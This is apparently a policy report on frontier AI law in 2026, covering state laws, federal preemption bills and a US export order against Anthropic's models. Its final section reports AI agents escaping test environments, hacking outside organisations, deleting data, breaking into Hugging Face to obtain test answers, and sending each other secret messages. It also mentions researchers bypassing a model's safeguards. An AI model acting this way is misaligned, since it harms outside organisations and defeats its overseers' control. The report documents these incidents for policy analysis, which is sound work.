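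The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. On November 30, 2026, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Companies signed the Seoul commitments themselves, but the compact would be an agreement between governments, so it would affect developers only if governments then changed their laws or put pressure on companies. There is no agreed text yet, and therefore no inspector or consequence for a breach. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so a strict agreement would be valuable but hard to get.

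### Which commitments became law

Several of the Seoul promises have since become duties, though no jurisdiction has adopted all of them.

| Seoul commitment | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | Duty under the AI Act | Large developers must describe their approach, follow it and publish summaries | Duty under Article 32 |
| Reduce those risks | Duty under the AI Act | Only as far as the developer's framework promises | Duty under Article 32 |
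| Publish a safety framework | Code only, as a summary where necessary | Duty for large developers | Not in Article 32 |
| Protect unreleased weights | Code; the Act requires adequate cybersecurity | Framework must describe how | Not in Article 32 |
| Use outside testers | Code, with exceptions | Disclosure only in California and New York; Illinois also requires a yearly compliance audit from 2028, which need not test the model | Not in Article 32 |
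| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Code, by the company's own criteria | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Not in Article 32 |

(New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework duty in Illinois on January 1, 2028.)

Safety frameworks and proposals to require them predate the Seoul commitments, so the commitments were not necessarily their cause. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required a safety protocol, three months before the summit. CSIS says governments and companies developed these rules together, and notes that the Seoul text is among the lightest it compared, probably because it was negotiated with the companies.

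That history may explain why the promise to hold back dangerous models has fared worst. A company that has already written a framework loses little by publishing it, but a ban on release could force it to give up a product. New York's legislature passed such a ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated its removal.

The Seoul commitments do not require companies to report incidents to a government, but laws in the EU and all three states now do. The commitments also contain no whistleblower protections, which California enacted in 2025.

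## Federal attempts to replace the state laws

President Trump and members of both parties in Congress want one national policy to replace the state laws on frontier AI. Replacing state law with federal law is called preemption. A federal statute can set a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which blocks them. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither for frontier AI, so developers must still follow state laws.

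### What can override a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the US Constitution, federal statutes and treaties outrank state law, but the clause does not list executive orders. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it binds anyone else only if the president is using a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Congress has never given a president the power to suspend state AI laws. If Trump signed an order declaring SB 53 void, California's attorney general could still seek a fine under the law, and the developer could not use the order as a defence.

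Congress could override SB 53 by passing a law. A court could strike it down for violating the Constitution or for conflicting with an existing federal law. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress has given them.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order could not void those laws itself, so it directed federal officials to pressure the states through lawsuits, grants and agency rules.

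**Lawsuits.** The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's legislature soon replaced that law with a less demanding one. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, because legislators had already postponed the original law. The task force appears not to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act.

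**Grants.** The order directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some of the money left in a $42 billion broadband program from states that have them. Congress may attach clear conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress did not make AI policy a condition of the broadband money, so a state could argue that the department added the condition itself. Despite the threat, New York finished the RAISE Act in March 2026 and Illinois passed its law in May. The planned order may have helped weaken New York's bill earlier.

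The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. This comes closest to what the frontier laws cover. But Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, so its authority over AI developers is doubtful. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. None of the three frontier laws requires a model to change its answers. Neither agency appears to have displaced any of these laws.

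### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. A challenger could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate trade too heavily because it sets rules for models that people use in all fifty states and has no express territorial limit.

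The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, and nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. Farmers in Iowa therefore had to change their barns or give up Californian customers. The producers argued that a state may not control conduct elsewhere, even if it treats local and outside firms alike. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and upheld the ban.

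A frontier developer challenging New York's law would be in much the same position as the farmers, because the law applies equally to companies from any state and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

SB 53 is more open to challenge than the pork law, which applied to sales in California. SB 53 could in theory apply to a Texas company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it to Californians, and *Ross* does not clearly protect a law that directly regulates business with no connection to the state. But a court could avoid this problem by reading a territorial limit into SB 53, and a challenger based in San Francisco would struggle to object to how the law applies in Texas.

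Challengers could also ask a court to weigh the law's burden on trade against its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about this test. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh that burden against a moral interest in animal welfare. A state defending a frontier law could point to its residents' safety, which courts are more used to weighing. The burden also looks small for a company that already publishes most of what the laws require.

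### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework forces it to state opinions on the disputed questions of how dangerous its products are and what level of risk is tolerable.

Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online companies assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state would have received those assessments only on request, so a court may block a requirement to write a report even if the report is kept confidential.

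States can reasonably reply that under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, courts review a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services much more leniently. Whether model weights were stolen and whether a company used outside testers are both factual matters. SB 53 also concerns deaths, injuries and property damage, whereas the other two Californian laws made companies judge what other people say online. xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, partly as compelled speech, and a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026.

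The duty to report incidents is therefore probably the hardest part of the frontier laws to challenge in court, and the duty to publish judgments about catastrophic risk is probably the easiest. A First Amendment ruling against the duty to publish would also limit Congress, because the amendment applies to federal law too. If a court instead struck down SB 53 for burdening interstate commerce, Congress could reenact it word for word.

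A lawsuit against one of these laws would also need a willing plaintiff. The Justice Department could sue a state itself. Among developers, it would be awkward for Anthropic or OpenAI to sue, because Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has endorsed the three states' common approach. xAI is more likely to sue, since it has sued over both Colorado's law and AB 2013.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress first tried to stop state regulation without replacing it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium in a large budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. It would have placed no reporting, incident or audit duties on developers. Senators discussed cutting the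 moratorium to five years, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

The moratorium might also have faced a constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws. A preemption clause has to regulate private parties, by imposing duties on them or granting them rights. Supporters could have argued that the moratorium gave companies a right to be free of state AI rules, but a bill that also sets federal duties for developers is easier to defend.

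### The Great American AI Act draft

The next major proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, offered something in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026.

The draft's duties resemble those in SB 53. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a report with each new model. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The draft defines an incident to include any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", whether or not it causes harm. Read literally, this would cover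 a user tricking a model into answering one question it should have refused.

The draft would require much more outside review than state laws do. An independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI, would review each large developer every six months. It would audit the developer's compliance and also assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas Illinois requires only the compliance audit.

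In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) states that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, and lists AB 2013 separately as a law the draft would preempt. States would lose the power to enforce their own statutes in both cases, but Congress would replace only the frontier laws with something similar.

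*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but argues that it would do more harm than good as written, because "specifically regulating" could cover much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not only what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk worked as a rule for slaughterhouses, and federal law barred states from adding their own. By the same logic, a state law on chatbots for children might be invalid if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock also thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

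The three-year limit on preemption also applies to the federal duties on frameworks and incidents, which would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Large developers would have a year to publish their first framework, so that duty might last only two years.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July. According to Capitol Releases, they had reworked the draft during seven weeks of feedback, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the earlier version in June, endorsed the new one.

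The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' compute threshold but classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. A large developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A young company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have the heavier duties of a large developer, though it falls well below the states' revenue threshold. A company with no revenue would not have these duties under either system.

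| | Moratorium (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Large developers | Large developers, to federal minimum standards |
| Report on each new model | None | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue | All frontier developers |
| Normal incident deadline | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compliance audit | None | Every six months | Yearly for large developers |
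| Review of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Every six months for large developers | At least every six months for very large developers |
| State laws | Ceiling on nearly all AI rules for ten years | Ceiling on rules for model development for three years | Permanent ceiling on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could fix the vagueness that SB 53 allows. The maximum federal fine would be $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. A California court might treat the same breach as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

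The reviewers of very large developers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard permits more danger from a more useful model, and the bill includes no method for comparing, for example, a small chance of a pandemic with faster medical research. A developer that received a bad review would have to respond in writing within 14 days, but the bill provides no fine for rejecting the reviewer's advice.

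If the danger were imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws includes a comparable power.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. But California's whistleblower rules would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's preemption clause covers developers' disclosures and reports, not their employees'.

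### What the FRONTIER Act would block

The preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. It has no expiry date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms that the sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act.

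The word "new" could undermine that aim. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because they applied before Congress acted. A state might also argue that it can keep enforcing a duty identical to a federal one, because such a duty adds nothing new. The sponsors' summary counts against the first argument, but judges give more weight to a statute's text. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

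If the clause displaces the state laws, it would apparently do so as soon as the bill became law. The under secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks. A developer that lost control of a model in the second month might have no federal system for reporting the incident and no enforceable duty to report it to California. Delaying preemption until the federal system was running would close this gap.

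The clause also leaves out some of the strictest rules a state could write. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly forbid a release ban like the one New York dropped, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. On the text alone, a state might be able to ban a dangerous model but not to require a report about it. A developer could still argue that the ban is invalid because it obstructs the federal scheme.

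States would keep their generally applicable laws, including consumer protection laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws could probably continue. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal act, although a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

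### Later proposals

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, which generally means they must take reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty would demand more of a developer than publishing a framework, but the company might learn what counted as reasonable only after a court or regulator had judged its conduct.

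On November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a revision of her proposal, and an outline of a separate SAFE AI Act came out the same day. Both would set federal minimum requirements and leave stricter state rules in place.

A federal floor would save developers less work than a ceiling because states could still require more. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter, but a company would still have to register in New York and pay for an audit in Illinois. It can also be unclear which rule is stricter. A federal review of whether safeguards are adequate would be a harder test than the Illinois audit, but it might miss a company's broken promise that the Illinois auditor would catch.

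Other bills would add duties without creating a full national framework. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if their company has broken no law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation program before releasing them.

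### What would happen to the Illinois audit

Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit from January 1, 2028. The December 2025 order does not change that requirement, and a federal lawsuit would change it only if a court ruled against Illinois. The bills would affect it differently depending on their wording, assuming that Congress had enacted each of the 2026 bills on January 1, 2027.

- Under the moratorium, Illinois could not have enforced the audit until 2035, and no federal audit would have replaced it.
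- Under the June draft, Illinois could not enforce the audit until January 2030. Developers would instead need a broader federal review twice a year, starting by January 2028. When preemption ended, the Illinois requirement would probably become enforceable again, just as the federal framework duty expired.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit would probably disappear for good, and a federal audit copied largely from it would be due by the same date, January 1, 2028. The federal auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework. Very large developers would also need the review of their safeguards.
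- Under the Senate draft, Illinois would probably lose the audit, and developers would have a duty of care.
- Under the two November proposals, the audit would stay if it counted as stricter than the federal rule. Illinois could still choose to accept a federal audit in its place through the act's federal equivalence clause.

The FRONTIER Act would free some companies from audits. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. OpenAI, which is well above both federal thresholds, would face more outside scrutiny under the bill than Illinois requires.

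### One national rule or many

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credit the states with serious work but argue that the risks of AI cross state lines. A stolen model could cause as much harm in Ohio, which has no frontier law, as in California. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office also argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

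Differences between the state frontier laws are a weak argument for replacing them, because a developer can satisfy their main duties with a single strict procedure. State laws on chatbots, hiring and training data differ much more, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in place while removing the frontier laws, whose differences burden developers least.

Bullock makes a better case for federal action, based on government capacity. AI may soon raise national security problems that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to handle, and an agency can't build that expertise in a few months. He expects the Illinois audit to suffer from a lack of state capacity, because the act doesn't explicitly empower any state agency to set detailed standards. Without such standards, auditors could compete to be the least demanding. He also points to xAI, which complies with SB 53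 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could demand more.

That argument depends on Congress funding the agency and on its leaders taking the job seriously. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with about $15 million now. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. States could do little about a weak federal regulator if it replaced them entirely, so the sponsors let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

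The record of the past two years favours letting the states experiment. Three states have passed frontier AI laws in that time, and Congress has passed none. Bullock notes that the June draft of the federal bill took some of its language almost word for word from SB 53. Between June and July, Obernolte and Trahan shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to the 72 hours that New York and Illinois had chosen, and added a separate yearly audit modelled on the one Illinois had just enacted. The federal bill would probably have been weaker without the state laws.

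A federal ceiling would end this process in the areas it covered. If a new kind of incident appeared in 2028, states could not require developers to report it, and Congress might take years to act. A badly drafted law in one large state can also affect users everywhere, though state legislatures have been cautious so far.

A federal ceiling would avoid much of this objection if it preempted only the state duties that Congress actually replaces, and only once the federal duties take effect. Bullock said he would consider such a direct exchange "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act comes close to this on subject matter but not on timing. A floor would be the safer choice for anyone who doubts that the federal agency will do its job, and it would cost the few companies involved relatively little.

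### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill appears not to have advanced since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

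The election makes a broad ceiling less likely. Republicans could not pass one through the new House without Democratic votes. Trahan, who accepted a ceiling in June and July, stopped supporting one after her party won, presumably because she no longer needs to offer it to get a bill through the House. Democrats can't easily enact a floor either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has tried to stop state regulation since 2025, can veto whatever passes.

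Smith expects the differing state laws to remain in force after the midterms but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress meets, so developers will have to comply with it before that Congress could pass such a standard.

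## The June 2026 US order on foreign access to Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Congress has not given the federal government a way to take a dangerous AI model off the market, but the order had much the same result. Such an order could put a developer in a true conflict, where it can obey one government only by disobeying another, because the EU can demand access to the same models.

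### What the order said

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable to the public and gave Mythos to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes this requirement.

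The letter also treated giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so it covered Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco. CSIS describes the order as blocking people who are not US citizens, which is slightly too broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules do not count lawful residents as foreign. Organisations incorporated abroad do count as foreign under the rules.

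The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly. Blocking users by location would not have helped, because some foreign citizens live in the United States. Anthropic therefore cut off Americans as well, which is an extreme case of the non-divisibility that Bradford describes.

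The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior administration official also complained about Anthropic's response to the concerns.

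Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). With that list, Anthropic could now separate permitted users from everyone else. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the order entirely, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also flags more harmless coding requests.

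According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter made the withdrawal conditional on Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can require a licence again if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter sets no criteria for such a decision and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing.

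### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce can impose this requirement by writing to a single company, without consulting the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

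Neither provision fits the order well. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. More basically, export law controls the transfer of goods, software and technical information, and a Fable user receives answers to questions, not the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power now.

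The government's best reply is probably that access may transfer some of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, which a skilled engineer can partly turn back into source code. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover compiled software, despite that possibility.

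An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had. A developer that receives such an order can't wait for a ruling, because ignoring it risks criminal penalties.

### Whether Anthropic faced a true conflict

Anthropic had duties in the EU while the order was in force. Fable came out after August 2025, so the AI Act's duties for new models would have applied from its release. But none of these duties required Anthropic to keep the model on sale, so withdrawing Fable everywhere let the company obey the US order without breaking EU law.

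A company can nearly always leave the market legally, because AI safety laws set requirements for companies that offer a model but hardly ever require them to offer one. Leaving is expensive, though, and it hurts customers who have done nothing wrong.

The June order would have conflicted with EU requirements if the European Commission had demanded something the order prohibited, but that does not appear to have happened. The Commission could not yet compel access to a model, because its enforcement powers began a month after the order ended. There is also no public sign that it had asked for voluntary access to Fable or Mythos.

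If Commerce issued the same order today, the outcome could be different. Suppose the Commission was already investigating a model on the European market and asked to test it. Taking the model off sale might not end the investigation, because the Commission could still want to know whether the provider had broken the law earlier. The provider would risk a large fine if it refused access, and would violate the American order if it gave access without a licence.

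The provider would first apply for a licence, which would resolve the problem if Commerce granted it. If Commerce refused, or did not decide before the Commission's deadline, the provider could not obey both the US order and the Commission. The AI Act allows a fine only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The provider could argue that it did neither, but a company that withholds access to follow another government's order does so intentionally. The Commission could also appoint American experts to run the tests in the United States, though they would still have to be careful about what they sent back to Brussels.

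The order controlled the models, so Anthropic could apparently still have sent the AI Office a written report about them. But the Code of Practice also calls for samples of a model's outputs. The Harvard essay discusses a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that an individual output might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. Under that theory, sending the AI Office a sample of working attack code might require a licence. Lutnick's letter did not mention individual outputs.

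### Foreign testers and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. From June 12, Anthropic would have needed a licence before the institute could use either model again. The licence requirement was a setback for the institute but not a legal conflict, because no British law required Anthropic to provide the models. Some foreign governments began to doubt whether they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

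The order also made it harder for Anthropic to meet its other duties. The company may normally have relied on foreign employees, among others, to investigate a safety incident or repeat a test. The deadlines for reporting incidents did not change, so it would have had to do that work with citizens and lawful residents, which was possible but might have been slow.

The closest thing to a clash between governments came in September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the administration wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did, "because they're American companies". The two governments' demands differ but don't conflict, since a developer can satisfy both by submitting a model to the US first and the UK second. But the British testers may then have too little time before the release to find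 anything useful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June executive order on AI security as reinforcing a state's claim to assess a model before anyone else.

### Voluntary tests in the United States

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, tests models under agreements with their developers. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in June the White House pressed Meta to join.

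President Trump added a second arrangement on June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic. His executive order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. An earlier draft had said 90 days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to do three things:

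- create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities;
- decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model";
- design the voluntary framework under which developers take part.

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House did not publish the framework. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

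A developer can decline to take part in these tests without breaking any law. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer only limits how officials may read that part of the order, and it didn't stop Commerce from using its separate export powers against Anthropic.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and Bullock also describes the export order as de facto licensing. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI then limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration reportedly approved a broad release on July 8.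 No law required OpenAI to wait those twelve days, so the government's request was binding in practice.

OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had worked with federal testers for two years and also sells to the Defense Department. But it had just seen Commerce force a rival's model offline and could not safely assume that it wouldn't happen again.

Anthropic has even less freedom to refuse. It has promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. If it stopped cooperating on future releases, Commerce could claim that Anthropic had broken the June 30 terms and require a licence again. That possibility makes the voluntary commitment close to a legal duty, though the legal basis for requiring a licence is doubtful.

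Taking part doesn't guarantee a smooth release. Anthropic worked with the US government on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still had to withdraw the model three days after it. Developers also face uneven pressure to take part. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Chinese laboratories that publish such models have little reason to seek Washington's approval, and the US can't use export licences to retrieve a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

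### Secrecy against publication

The executive order makes its tests of hacking ability classified, while California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The two requirements do not conflict, because California allows redactions for national security. In all nine schemes that CSIS compared, the published text may likewise be redacted or summarised.

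A developer that withheld classified test results would have to be careful about what it still published. Suppose its own tests suggested that a model was poor at hacking, but classified government tests showed the opposite. Publishing only its own result might violate California's ban on misleading statements. The developer could obey that ban and keep the government's results secret by leaving out its own result and stating that it had withheld material for national security reasons. The public would then learn very little about the model's hacking ability.

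The EU's Model Reports probably cause no conflict either, since the Code makes a similar exception. A formal request for information from the Commission is riskier because it comes under the AI Act rather than the voluntary Code. If the Commission demanded a test result that US law forbade the developer to share, the developer could face a true conflict. No such demand has become public.

### Redacted and complete documents

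A developer can publish a redacted safety framework in California and send the complete one to the AI Office. The two requirements differ but do not conflict, since California permits redaction but does not require it.

A developer may still worry that a complete document filed with a regulator will leak, or that a court elsewhere will order the company to produce its own copy. That worry gives the company a reason to write a less candid document, but doesn't prevent it from obeying both regimes.

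Two laws conflict only if one prohibits the developer from disclosing something that the other requires it to disclose. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require developers to show their auditors unredacted documents. If those documents contained export-controlled information, a foreign member of the audit team might not be allowed to read them. The auditor could assign that part to American staff, so the developer could usually still comply with both laws.

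Tests by several governments mostly duplicate each other. CAISI, the British institute and an outside evaluator working under the EU's Code might all measure how well the same model can hack, and a developer can often give them access during the same weeks. But one test can't always replace another. If the American results are classified, the developer can't show them to the AI Office as evidence of outside testing and will need a separate evaluation for Europe.

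## The 2026 hacking incidents under each reporting rule

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computer systems of outside organisations. No one is known to have been physically injured. OpenAI reported its most serious case to the EU's AI Office, but California officials concluded that state law did not require the company to report it. The two laws define an incident differently, and that matters more here than their deadlines.

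### What the models did

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. In each, Anthropic gave a Claude model a hacking exercise and told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But a setup mistake had left the exercises connected to the internet, and the models entered real organisations' systems. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

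Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had changed its view after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, whereas Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Pho reports for Mission Local that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to leave each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

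In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website and used it as a message board. Independent security researchers say the agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, and tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws.

Much less is public about the other two companies. Meta disclosed a similar breakout soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

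On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in this case.

### Who disclosed what, and when

| Incident | How it became public | Known notice to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI named its own models on July 21 | Report to the EU's AI Office |
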